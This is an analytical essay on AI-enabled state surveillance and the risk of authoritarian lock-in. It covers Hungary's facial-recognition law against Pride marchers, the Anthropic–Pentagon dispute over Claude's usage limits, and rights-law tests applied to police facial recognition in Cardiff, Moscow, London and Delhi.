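The differences between autocracies and democracies were smaller than expected. In both, officials linked databases, used administrative records for policing and skipped the human checks meant to prevent mistakes. Moscow's Sfera is the clearest example of a tool being put to a new use. The city introduced it so that passengers could pay by showing their faces. By 2022, police had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests, and some earlier protesters reported being arrested before public holidays, before any protest had begun. In the United States, informal sharing with private camera owners and local police has given federal agents a way around state laws on number-plate data. Flock Safety has cameras in more than 6,000 cities, and responsibility is split so widely among the company,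 the police and neighbourhood associations that nobody could easily shut the network down.

However, Sania and colleagues looked only for features that enable abuse and left those that prevent it for later research, so their study could not have found that democracies restrain their systems better, even if they do. It also gives a welfare pilot the same weight as a system that sent people to detention camps. Some of its results do suggest restraint in democracies. Amsterdam's system is the only one that officials are confirmed to have dismantled, and the only two that outside experts evaluated in cooperation with local officials were both in democracies. The study is good evidence that democracies already have the components of an authoritarian surveillance system, but it cannot show how likely they are to combine them into one.

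*Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, an earlier Oxford-led paper from 2025 by Barez, Friend and colleagues, helps explain why democratic safeguards fail. It surveys examples and takes no position on whether AI is a main cause of the worldwide decline in democracy. The paper groups the failures by four technical features: AI can take in data on whole populations, reach conclusions nobody can explain, act on predictions, and work in real time. Britain and France allowed bulk interception of communications while barring oversight bodies from inspecting the raw data. In the Netherlands, members of parliament learned only from leaks about a system that scored people for welfare fraud. Courts reviewed the London police's face scanning at protests months after it happened.

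Barez and colleagues attribute much of this to the "security exception", democracies' habit of suspending their usual standards when officials invoke security. Commercial interests also contribute. Amazon's doorbell-camera business, Ring, had partnerships with more than 1,300 American police departments. But examples chosen because something went wrong can't show how often safeguards work, and some of these cases ended well. A Dutch court, for example, halted the welfare scoring system in 2020. The delays are more worrying. Correction took months or years, which is tolerable when officials are careless but may be too slow when a government is using that time to weaken the courts.

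### Hungary

Hungary is the closest thing to a test of gradual democratic erosion within the European Union. It held regular elections throughout Viktor Orbán's 16 years of continuous rule, but V-Dem came to classify it as an autocracy. Under a 2015 law, the state built a national database of faces from identity documents. The authorities could search it, but until 2025 this was a fairly ordinary policing tool.

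In March 2025 Hungary's parliament banned assemblies that broke a 2021 "child protection" law, which restricted the portrayal of homosexuality to minors. The ban targeted Budapest's annual Pride march. Parliament also let the police use facial recognition to identify people who attended a banned event, and set fines of up to 200,000 forints, about €500. Police banned that June's march, but the city's mayor declared it a municipal event and well over 100,000 people came. The Straits Times' *Hungary's LGBTQ+ community marches for its rights after years of rollback* (2026) describes it as a mass protest. In July the police announced that they would not penalise participants.

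Rights groups argued that the new power broke the EU's AI Act, whose ban on real-time facial recognition in public had taken effect a month before the vote. The ban has exceptions for serious matters such as terrorism and missing people, but not for joining a parade. However, Hungarian police were to send still images to a forensic institute for comparison, which the government could present as retrospective facial recognition. The groups said the searches could be fast enough to count as real-time. The distinction hardly matters to someone deciding whether to march, since the fine is the same however long the match takes. The European Commission said it was examining the law. It had already taken Hungary to the EU's Court of Justice over the 2021 act, but that case concerned the restrictions on content, not facial recognition.

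Orbán then lost power, and Péter Magyar's government took office in May 2026. In June the police accepted the notice for that year's march. Rules that the authorities could use against marchers were still in force, and civil society groups asked the government and parliament to repeal them (HVG, *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő*, 2026). Tens of thousands of people marched without restrictions (Lavers, *Tens of thousands participate in post-Orbán Budapest Pride march*, 2026). On 13 October parliament voted to remove the anti-LGBTQ provisions from the 2021 law. Human rights advocates welcomed the vote but said decisive gaps remained (Bayer, *Kurswechsel in Ungarn*, 2026). It is unclear whether the police have also lost their wider power to use facial recognition against people suspected of minor offences.

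Hungary is evidence against lock-in, at least with the technology of 2025. The threat of identification did not stop people from marching, and voters removed a government that had held office for 16 years. But this was a mild test, because the fines were small, the police did not impose them, and opponents could organise openly and win an election. Even after the change of government, the marchers in June 2026 depended on a friendly government choosing not to use its powers, and a later one might choose differently.

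The case also shows why rights campaigners do not want rules that depend on whether a country is classed as a democracy. They could object to the Hungarian law without deciding whether Hungary was still one. Supporters of a measure against autocracies alone would have had to settle that question first, over the objections of Hungary's government, which had a vote in the EU.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

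In the United States, a company that had spent years warning about China tested the same principle. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei calls for a hard line against AI abuses within democracies. He argues that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He considers mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home completely illegitimate. He is less categorical about autonomous weapons, because democracies may need them to defend themselves.

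By then the US military and intelligence agencies were already using Anthropic's AI model, Claude, for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That same January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth (whose department the Trump administration calls the Department of War) told his staff to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave Anthropic until the 27th to accept that term, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the court's opinion, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

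Amodei refused on 26 February. In his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he gave different reasons for the two limits. He said that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. Fully autonomous weapons, he said, might one day be critical to national defence, but current AI was too unreliable to control them. He added that neither limit had so far hindered the armed forces' use of Claude, and that the department had threatened both to label Anthropic a security risk and to use the law to force it to remove the safeguards. He called these threats contradictory because the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was essential.

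Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell responded to Anthropic's fears by writing that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. It wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes. On this view, the dispute was about who decides how the model is used, and a supplier should not be able to veto a lawful use. This is a serious point because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. But if the department neither wanted nor was allowed to carry out mass surveillance, it is hard to see how the written limit would have hindered it.

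President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk". Amodei said the government had never before applied that label to an American company. On 6 March the department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic sued on 9 March.

The case split in two because the government had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier but blocked the wider punishment, which included telling military contractors not to do even unrelated business with Anthropic (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). She found that the government had wanted to make "a public example" of the company for criticising it (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds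 Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

On 25 September, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit ruled the other way, voting two to one to uphold the department's decision under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing tasks that the department considered authorised (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that a supplier that openly enforces its own limits is not the sort of danger for which the law allows blacklisting, ABC News reported. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading of the law when Congress's own words pointed to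 different threats.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree. It had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Judge Lin's ruling also remained in effect. Even so, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon expected in September to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October.

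The dispute bears on a proposal by Davidson and colleagues, who count a supplier's technically enforced terms of service among the few safeguards that a power-seeking leader could not remove alone. Anthropic kept its terms, and the government has not forced it to drop them. But a limit on state surveillance that exists only in a contract depends on the government's continued agreement. The government could change suppliers, and the appeals court accepted that a supplier's restrictions can be grounds for excluding it. Other companies now have a financial reason not to impose similar restrictions.

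### Records the government can buy

Parnell's statement that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal is only partly right. The US Constitution generally requires a warrant for a search, and in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Supreme Court held that police usually need one to obtain a person's location history from a phone company. But many apps also record a phone's location, and their makers sell the data to brokers, who resell it. Government agencies have bought such records without a warrant, on the theory that buying something on the open market is not a search.

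The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it bought phone location data and did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant. Its staff had received permission to search the American records five times in two and a half years. According to Amodei, the government can also buy records of people's web browsing and of whom they associate with. He notes that the intelligence agencies have acknowledged the privacy concerns and that members of both parties in Congress oppose the practice. The House of Representatives passed a bill to stop these purchases in April 2024, but the Senate did not vote on it before that Congress ended.

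Five searches in thirty months hardly amount to mass surveillance, but people were protected partly because examining such records took staff and time. Someone had to notice that a phone kept at a certain address overnight also went to a clinic, a mosque or a union meeting, and then connect it to a name and a browsing history. AI could do this for everyone in the database at once, combining records that might be harmless alone into a full picture of each person's life. Nobody would have to break the law or install a camera, so a promise to stay within the law does not rule this out.

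### Where the line falls

Anthropic's refusal is evidence against the common suspicion that supporters of the lock-in argument worry about surveillance only when China does it. Amodei applied a limit to his own government and kept to it even though his company lost a major customer as a result. But one company is a small sample, and its limit was narrower than anything a rights organisation would accept. It covered only domestic surveillance, and Amodei's statement expressly supported lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence.

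One objection is that mass surveillance is hard to define even within a democracy. Wittes (2026), in *The Situation*, supported Anthropic's lawsuit but pointed out that "mass surveillance" is not a term in American surveillance law. Cameras that compare everyone approaching the Pentagon with images of known terrorists are a legal form of it, while intercepting Americans' communications in bulk without warrants would be "wildly illegal". A ban on only illegal surveillance would add nothing to the Pentagon's offer, so Anthropic must have wanted to exclude some lawful surveillance, but it did not define which.

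Wittes considered tying the limit to whether Congress had authorised the collection. Claude could then help with Section 702, a programme that targets individual foreigners abroad, but not with collection that rests only on a presidential order. He rejected this because these rules mainly cover communications and cover little about satellite images, bank records or DNA. He suggested that the limit should apply to covertly acquiring bulk data on Americans without a warrant or other legal process, whether or not the data are communications. It would not apply to analysing data the government already held.

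This would be clearer, but it would leave out much of what worries Amodei. In his example, a government assembles records it has lawfully bought, and the new danger comes from analysing them. If Claude could not buy the records but could analyse them after an official bought them, the government would end up with the same picture of everyone's life. Wittes has a good reason for his exception, since a ban on analysing large datasets about people could also stop research on vaccination or the economy. A better rule might depend on the purpose of the analysis and forbid compiling profiles of people nobody suspects of anything.

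The other objection concerns foreigners. Human rights belong to people regardless of citizenship, so a campaigner sees little difference between profiling everyone in Ohio and profiling everyone in Jordan. Surveillance aimed at foreigners can also reach people at home. Under Section 702, the US government may target only foreigners abroad, but it also collects the messages that Americans exchange with them. Barez and colleagues leave surveillance of foreigners outside their survey, without claiming that it matters less, and they warn that capabilities developed for military use move rapidly into domestic policing. The two descriptions of Anthropic's limit also differ in whom they cover. "Domestic" surveillance could include everyone in the country, whereas surveillance "of Americans" might leave out migrants.

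Amodei accepts foreign intelligence because he thinks democracies have to defend themselves against autocracies and should use AI to do it. A democracy that stopped spying abroad would not make its rivals stop, and it might miss preparations for an attack. The lock-in argument also suggests a reason that does not depend on rivalry. A government stays in power against its voters' wishes by controlling the people who could remove it, and those people are in its own country. American agencies that read messages in Jordan may violate Jordanians' rights, but this does not help a president stay in office after losing an election.

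That reasoning supports a slightly different boundary from the one Amodei drew. The risk of lock-in depends on whether a government has coercive power over the people it watches, and that power can extend beyond its borders. Israel used Lavender on people in Gaza, who had no vote in Israeli elections and could not remove the government selecting targets among them. And if a coup in the leading AI power could give its leaders control over the rest of the world, as Davidson and colleagues fear, any files the state held on foreigners would cover people those leaders now ruled. Someone worried about permanent rule should therefore want to limit surveillance of everyone under a state's control, including non-citizens and people in occupied territory. A rights campaigner would still ask why the limits should not protect everyone else too.

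## What is the rights case against police facial recognition in democracies?

Rights campaigners judge police facial recognition by a legal test that applies equally to elected and unelected governments. The rights to privacy, free expression and peaceful assembly are not absolute, but a state may interfere with them only if it meets three conditions. *Legality* means that a clear law, published in advance, permits the interference and limits what officials may do. *Necessity* means that the interference meets a pressing need that a milder measure would not meet. *Proportionality* means that the benefit justifies the harm to the people affected.

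The test is based on treaties. The European Convention on Human Rights protects private life in Article 8 and free expression in Article 10, and people can take complaints against its member states to a court in Strasbourg. The UN's International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects similar freedoms and binds more than 170 states, including Britain, the United States, India and Russia. China signed the covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it, so in China's case campaigners rely on a standard that the government has endorsed but is not bound by.

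In a 2020 report, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights applied the test to protests. She advised the police not to record people at assemblies unless there were concrete signs of serious crime, and noted doubts about whether facial recognition at a peaceful protest could ever be necessary and proportionate. The European Court of Human Rights later quoted the report at length in *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023).

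### A passer-by in Cardiff

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, walked near a police van using live facial recognition in a Cardiff shopping street in December 2017, and was close to another deployment of the technology at a defence exhibition the following March. He was not on a watchlist, and South Wales Police did not dispute that their cameras had captured his face. He sued with support from the campaign group Liberty.

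The Court of Appeal described the system in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). It raised an alert if the similarity score between a passer-by's face and one on the watchlist passed a threshold, which the police could usually change. An officer then looked at both pictures and decided whether to send colleagues to speak to the person. The force used the system about 50 times, with watchlists of 400 to 800 people, and may have scanned around 500,000 faces. Eight of the ten possible matches in the shopping street were correct, and these led to two arrests.

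Bridges won on legality because the judges thought the rules left too much to individual officers. South Wales Police could point to data protection law, a national code on surveillance cameras and their own policies, but none made clear who could go on a watchlist or where officers could put the cameras. The force had listed escaped prisoners and people wanted on warrants, but also missing people and anyone who might be of interest for intelligence purposes.

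Bridges lost on proportionality because the Court of Appeal weighed the system's potentially great benefits against its effect on him, which was minor because the software deleted the data on his face almost at once. The judges did not accept that a slight effect on one person carries more weight because many other people experience it too. They also ruled that the force had breached its equality duty by failing to check whether the software was biased by race or sex, although they had seen no clear evidence that it was.

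### A protester in Moscow

Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow underground in August 2019 with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist facing prison for peaceful protests. Police found pictures of the journey on Telegram, a messaging service, and worked out who he was. A week later they arrested him at a station. He said the officers told him that the underground's facial recognition cameras had identified him. A court ruled that the cardboard figure was a "quickly (de)assembled object", so his solo demonstration required advance notice, and fined him 20,000 roubles (about €283).

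Palmiotto and Menendez Gonzalez note in *Facial Recognition Technology, Democracy and Human Rights* that the Glukhin ruling was the Strasbourg court's first on facial recognition, and that the judges unanimously found violations of Articles 8 and 10. Glukhin had endangered nobody, and the judges saw no pressing need to use such an intrusive tool to find and arrest him. They also held that a state using facial recognition needs detailed rules and strong safeguards against abuse, especially when the system works live.

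### Same right, different failures

In both cases the police violated Article 8, but for different reasons. South Wales Police failed the legality test, a problem a force can fix by writing better rules. They did so and later resumed using the cameras. In Glukhin's case, clearer Russian rules would not have made the arrest acceptable, because the police had no good reason to use the technology on him.

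The difference has more to do with what the police did with each man's facial data than with the form of government. The software in Cardiff deleted the data, while the authorities in Moscow used it to punish a peaceful protest. The same objection would apply to a democracy that used the technology as Moscow did, and to Hungary's 2025 plan to fine people whom cameras identified at a banned Pride march.

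Neither court outlawed the technology. Cocito (2024), in *Glukhin v. Russia*, reads the Strasbourg ruling as leaving room for facial recognition if a state has detailed rules and adequate safeguards. But the British finding on proportionality may be less secure than it looks, because Bridges's case never went to Strasbourg. In an earlier case, the UK Supreme Court allowed the police to keep records on John Catt, a regular at peace demonstrations who had never been convicted of anything, and Strasbourg later decided that this was disproportionate.

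The rulings also had very different consequences. South Wales Police accepted their defeat and changed their policies. Russia had stopped communicating with the Strasbourg court in March 2022, when the Council of Europe expelled it, and Moscow had more than 220,000 cameras with live facial recognition that year. A universal rule restrained the government that was already more willing to obey judges. This gives people who fear lock-in a reasonable argument for adding export controls, but not for exempting Britain from the rule.

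### Britain's expansion

Live facial recognition has spread quickly in Britain since the Bridges ruling. The Metropolitan Police scanned more than 3 million people in London in the year to September 2025, according to Big Brother Watch (2025), which campaigns to stop the scanning. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests in the same period, or roughly one for every 3,000 people scanned. More than a quarter of those arrested were involved in violence against women and girls.

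The force then tried fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, mounting them on lampposts and similar structures instead of vans. More than 470,000 people passed them in six months and officers made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The police plan to bring fixed cameras to the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026) reports that they also intend to install permanent ones in December on Oxford Street, one of Europe's busiest shopping streets.

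Results elsewhere have been poor. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports that British Transport Police spent £320,000 on a trial that scanned more than 500,000 faces. The technology produced one false match and led directly to no arrests. Railway passengers may have included fewer people on the watchlist, but the trial shows that success in Croydon does not guarantee success everywhere.

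Parliament has never passed a law specifically about live facial recognition, but on 4 November 2026 the government announced that it would legislate. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promises an independent watchdog, compulsory testing for bias, and a statutory code of practice. The watchdog could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology, but only in extreme cases. The law would require police to act on intelligence and use the technology only where they believe wanted people could be present.

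That last condition is the government's answer to where the police may put cameras, a question South Wales Police could not answer in 2020. It may restrict very little. Wanted people could be on Oxford Street on any day, so a force could meet the condition there permanently. A stricter law might require evidence that a particular person, or people wanted for a particular crime, would be in the area at a certain time.

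The announcement gives less detail about who may go on a watchlist. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, the police used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions. The Home Office presents this as a success, and the arrests may have prevented serious harm. But the other 79 had apparently done nothing that justified an arrest that day. Parliament could decide openly whether the police may stop people like them, instead of leaving the decision to each force.

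William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan, but in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) he asks how the law will measure necessity and proportionality, and whether the watchdog will have enough money. When he wrote on 17 November, the government had not yet put its Police Reform Bill before Parliament, but it had already committed £11 million to triple the number of vans.

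### The case for the police

In defence of police use, the Police Law Blog's *Let's face it* compares live facial recognition with posting officers who have perfect memories at a public event to look out for up to 800 wanted people. It argues that nobody would object to those officers, so it is hard to see why a computer should not do the same job faster and more cheaply.

The Court of Appeal considered a similar argument in Bridges's case. The judges agreed that the police may watch and photograph people in public, but refused to treat facial recognition as equivalent because it is new and automated, uses sensitive data, and processes large numbers of people who are of no interest to the police. Cost also matters, although the judges did not rely on it, because no force could afford enough officers to watch every street and remember everyone they saw.

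The strongest practical argument for police facial recognition is the arrests it leads to. People arrested in Croydon included suspects wanted for rape, kidnapping and sexual assault, and one registered sex offender went to prison for two years. Mark Rowley, who heads the Metropolitan Police, argues in Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026) that policing will fail if it cannot keep up with criminals' technology. A victim whose attacker is still at large also has rights, and a state that could have found the attacker with little harm to others needs a reason for not doing so.

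The evidence on crime rates is weaker. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports that crime in the Croydon pilot area fell by 10.5 percent from the year before, and offences against women and girls by 21 percent. This before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the cameras from that of other changes. A fairer test would compare Croydon with similar areas that had no cameras.

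Watchlists can also include people in danger. South Wales Police listed missing and vulnerable people, so an alert about someone who is not wanted for arrest is not necessarily an abuse. Quickly finding a lost, confused child or a suicidal adult could save a life. But the cameras still scan everyone else, whoever is on the list.

Deleting unmatched faces reduces the harm considerably. In South Wales, the software immediately deleted the face data of anyone who did not match, without an officer seeing it. The police kept the ordinary video for 31 days. The judges considered automatic deletion crucial and hoped that the rules would require it, not just describe it as current practice. Without that requirement, a force could change a setting and turn a search for a few hundred people into a record of everybody's movements.

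British police also work under more scrutiny than their Russian counterparts, though the safeguards work slowly. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, audited five forces and made 107 recommendations, all of which the forces accepted at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff*. Bridges took his local force to court and won.

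The public seems to broadly support police use of facial recognition. The Home Office, drawing on a survey of 3,920 adults in England and Wales, reports strong support for the technology and a wish for stronger safeguards. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that when people were asked what matters most in regulating it, 53 percent named accuracy, 35 percent proper training for officers and 33 percent safeguards against bias. Accurate and unbiased software would do much to satisfy these people, but it would not satisfy most campaigners.

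### How often the software is wrong

Wanted people are rare in a crowd, so the police face the same problem with false alarms as a government looking for dissidents. Suppose cameras scan 50,000 people in a day, ten of whom are on the watchlist. The system finds eight of the ten and raises one false alert for every 10,000 scans, or about five in total. If officers acted on all 13 alerts, they would stop the wrong person 38 percent of the time, even though the software classified more than 99.9 percent of passers-by correctly.

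The Metropolitan Police report a much better rate. According to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, their cameras produced ten false alerts in the year to September 2025, or about one for every 300,000 people scanned. At that rate, the cameras in the example would run for six days and correctly identify 48 people before producing one false alert. Officers arrested none of the ten people and did not stop four of them. This is the force's own count, not a controlled test, and it does not measure how many people on the watchlist the cameras missed.

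Eight of the ten people falsely flagged were Black. Ten cases are too few to prove that the software is biased, and what they show depends on who walked past the cameras. London's population was 13.5 percent Black at the 2021 census. If false alerts had fallen at random on a crowd with the same makeup, the chance of eight or more of the ten being Black would be about four in a million. If half the people passing had been Black, it would be about one in 18. The watchlist also matters, because software tends to confuse people who look alike. A list with many Black faces will produce more false alerts about Black passers-by, even if the software works equally well on every face.

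Controlled tests avoid some of these problems. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the software that police in London and South Wales used for live scanning. At the recommended threshold, it found about one false alert per 60,000 passers-by with a watchlist of 1,000 faces, and about one per 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000. It found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups at that threshold, but at lower thresholds Black people set off more false alerts than others. A force can make the same software less fair by lengthening its watchlist or lowering its threshold, and a law that requires only a test of the software would not address this.

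In December 2025, the laboratory published results showing much larger differences in the software that British police used for retrospective searches of their national database. At one setting, searches for people who were not in the database wrongly produced a match 0.04 percent of the time for white people, 4 percent for Asian people and 5.5 percent for Black people. For Black women the figure was almost 10 percent. The Home Office says it has tested a replacement, which it describes as highly accurate and free of bias, and that forces can introduce it from 2027.

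### Wrongful arrests in the United States

The best-known wrongful arrests come from retrospective searches in the United States. Detroit police made two of them, both of Black people. In the first case, they had a poor-quality image of a man stealing watches from a shop. Their software suggested an old driving licence photograph of Robert Williams, and a security contractor who had not seen the theft picked him out of a set of photographs. Officers arrested Williams outside his home in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours. Three years later, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had nothing to do with.

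These cases share a cause that better software only partly removes. A retrospective search usually returns the most similar faces in the database, whether or not the offender is among them. The police may then show a witness a photograph of someone chosen because he looks like the offender. If the witness picks him, the choice looks like independent confirmation, but it may only repeat the software's mistake. A person stopped after a live alert can at least show an officer identification on the spot, while someone arrested months after a crime may struggle to prove where he was.

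Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in 2024. Its police agreed not to arrest anyone based on a face match alone, or on a photo line-up that follows directly from one. This remedy places little burden on the police, because detectives can still use the software to generate leads. In Britain, too, campaigners who asked the Metropolitan Police in June 2026 to wait for legislation cited a man who had been wrongly arrested after a face match.

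### If the software never made a mistake

Suppose the system in the illustrative example finds all ten people on the watchlist and raises no false alerts. Nobody is detained because of a mistaken match, and no ethnic group suffers more errors than another. The cameras still scan 49,990 people whom the police had no reason to look for.

| Objection | Does perfect accuracy answer it? | What else could |
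|---|---|---|
| Police stop or arrest the wrong person | Yes | Independent evidence before an arrest |
| Mistakes fall more heavily on some ethnic groups | Yes, but police may still scan some neighbourhoods more than others | Rules on where cameras go |
| Officers decide for themselves whom to look for | No | A law that defines who may be on a watchlist |
| Cameras scan everyone without suspicion | No | A ban, or use only in rare emergencies |
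| People stay away from protests | No, and it may make this worse | A ban on use at peaceful assemblies |
| A later government lists its opponents | No, and it makes this worse | Courts that can stop it, or no cameras to inherit |

Glukhin's case fits this example well, because the Moscow police had found the right man. More accurate cameras would only have helped them find him sooner. Campaigners who focus only on error rates therefore risk losing the argument when the software improves.

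More accurate facial recognition would weaken the most common complaint about police cameras in London, but it would strengthen the main worry about cameras in an autocracy, which is that they could help lock in a dictatorship. Anastasopoulos and Lian doubt that AI can secure a dictatorship, partly because false alarms would overwhelm the police. Without those false alarms, ordinary people would have less reason to fear wrongful arrest, but a ruler could find opponents more reliably.

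### Protests in Delhi

The remaining objections arise in India, a large democracy. In July 2026 the Delhi High Court was considering a petition about police surveillance of a protest by the Cockroach Janata Party at Jantar Mantar, the capital's traditional site for demonstrations. Kava and Karunakaran, writing for The News Minute, describe a growing police network that includes facial recognition and, at protests, Meta's camera-equipped smart glasses. An officer wearing the glasses can film a crowd without visibly pointing a camera at anyone.

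India is outside the European Convention, but its Supreme Court adopted a similar test in the 2017 *Puttaswamy* case, which recognised privacy as a fundamental right. The test requires a law, a legitimate aim and proportionate means. India has no law dedicated to facial recognition, so the police have a weak case on the first requirement. The data protection act of 2023 is a poor substitute for a law that limits the police, because it lets the government exempt its agencies.

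The purpose of a search matters as much as the technology. After the Delhi riots of February 2020, in which more than 50 people died, police were looking for people suspected of violence. The UN High Commissioner's advice does not rule out using existing recordings to identify suspects in serious crimes. Crow's Nest reports that in October 2026 French police were searching footage from 80,000 cameras for rioters. Such searches still need a proper legal basis and can go wrong, but the police are investigating a crime. When they film a peaceful demonstration to find out who attended, they are targeting people for exercising a right.

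### A ban or strict limits

Rights campaigners agree on much of this but not on the remedy. Some want the police to stop. In August 2026 eight organisations, including Liberty and Big Brother Watch, called on Nottinghamshire Police to immediately halt the introduction of live facial recognition. Collings (2026), in *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police to Halt*, summarises their complaint that the technology treats everyone as a suspect by default. ARTICLE 19, which gave evidence to the Strasbourg court in Glukhin's case, repeated its call for a moratorium on biometric technologies in response to the ruling.

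Others are trying to shape the law that would permit police facial recognition. Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026) reports that, two months before the Nottinghamshire letter, digital rights groups sent the Home Office a list of the human rights protections they considered the minimum for the planned framework. Webster accepts that the police may use the technology if legislation sets clear, enforceable limits. Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly, wants the police to pause their expansion, though she insists in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (2026) that she is not opposed to technology.

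These positions overlap in practice. A group can ask for a ban and still try to improve a bill it expects to pass, and a pause until Parliament acts suits people who hope for either a ban or strict limits. The positions conflict once a government offers good safeguards. A British law could, for example, allow police to run a live search only for a named murder suspect or a missing child, for one afternoon and with a judge's permission, and require them to delete every other face immediately. Supporters of strict limits could accept such a law, but supporters of a complete ban would have to reject it, even though the search might save a life.

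Their refusal goes back to the point Bridges lost on, where the Court of Appeal looked at the effect on one man and found it slight. Supporters of a ban think this misses a collective harm, because a whole city loses the ability to move about unidentified. They also doubt that the limits would last, since a government that owns the cameras can widen the list of permitted searches by amending a law. Supporters of limits can answer that the same is true of almost every police power, including arrest, and that democracies have usually controlled such powers rather than given them up. That answer depends on courts and legislatures staying strong enough to enforce the controls, so it is more convincing in Cardiff than it would have been in Budapest in 2025.

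## Why do face databases and border surveillance divide the two agendas?

Face databases and border surveillance largely affect foreigners. A domestic-only rule would cover Edward Bridges and Nikolay Glukhin, who each complained about the police of their own country. It would do nothing for a woman in Leeds whose holiday photographs are in a database that American immigration officers search, and it might do little for an asylum seeker in a Greek camp. Rights campaigners object to face databases and border surveillance for the same reasons they object to cameras in Cardiff, but people who fear permanent dictatorship have no reason to object without a further argument.

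### How Clearview AI works

Clearview AI is an American company that sells searches of faces copied from the web. The Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner v Clearview AI Incorporated* (2025) describes how this works, based on evidence from the company's chief lawyer. Automated programs copy pictures from public websites, along with the web address, any caption and, on social media, the profile name. The company discards pictures without a face. Its software turns each remaining face into a list of numbers and stores similar lists close together to make searching faster.

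A police officer then uploads a picture, perhaps a still from a security camera. The software converts that face in the same way and returns up to 120 stored pictures that resemble it, each with a coloured circle showing how close the likeness is. The officer decides whether they show the same person, and can click through to the pages where the pictures appeared, which may give the person's name, job or friends. Clearview copies only pages that anyone can open, but these can include pictures that a friend posted without the person's agreement.

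Clearview's database held about 20 billion images in October 2022. By February 2026 it had more than 60 billion, according to FedScoop, or about seven for every person on Earth, though many people will appear hundreds of times and others never. Clearview is also testing a tool that uses a single face search to start automated research into a person's online identity, background and associates, according to Kimery (2026) in *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition*.

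Clearview's best-documented customers are American. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests people for deportation, signed a $9.2 million contract in September 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which polices the border, signed a $225,000 contract in February 2026 that includes 15 licences for intelligence staff. Congress never voted on the CBP purchase separately. According to Biometric Update, it approves money for CBP's "targeting operations" as a whole, $315 million in the 2026 fiscal year, and the particular tools usually appear only in procurement records or internal budget papers.

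### Fines without payment

Regulators in five European countries have fined Clearview under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law, which Britain kept in its own version after leaving the EU. The law requires a legal basis for handling personal data and sets stricter conditions for biometric data. Vlačihová, in *60 miliard tváří*, lists fines of €20 million each in Italy and Greece, and France imposed the same amount. The Netherlands fined the company €30.5 million in 2024. Aleid Wolfsen, who chairs the Dutch regulator, said that this was not something that "could only happen in China", according to Fortune (2024). He accepted that facial recognition helps to catch criminals but did not think a commercial business should run it, according to JURIST's *Netherlands data protection authority fines US AI company 30.5M euros* (2024).

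The British fine brings the total to roughly €100 million. Clearview has paid none of it, according to CADE's *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping*, which reports a complaint by the Austrian privacy group noyb. Regulators have little to seize in Europe, where Clearview has no office and has not appointed the EU representative that the GDPR requires, and American courts do not normally enforce other countries' penalties. Hoan Ton-That, who then ran the company, responded to the French fine by saying that Clearview had no clients or premises in France and was not subject to EU privacy law.

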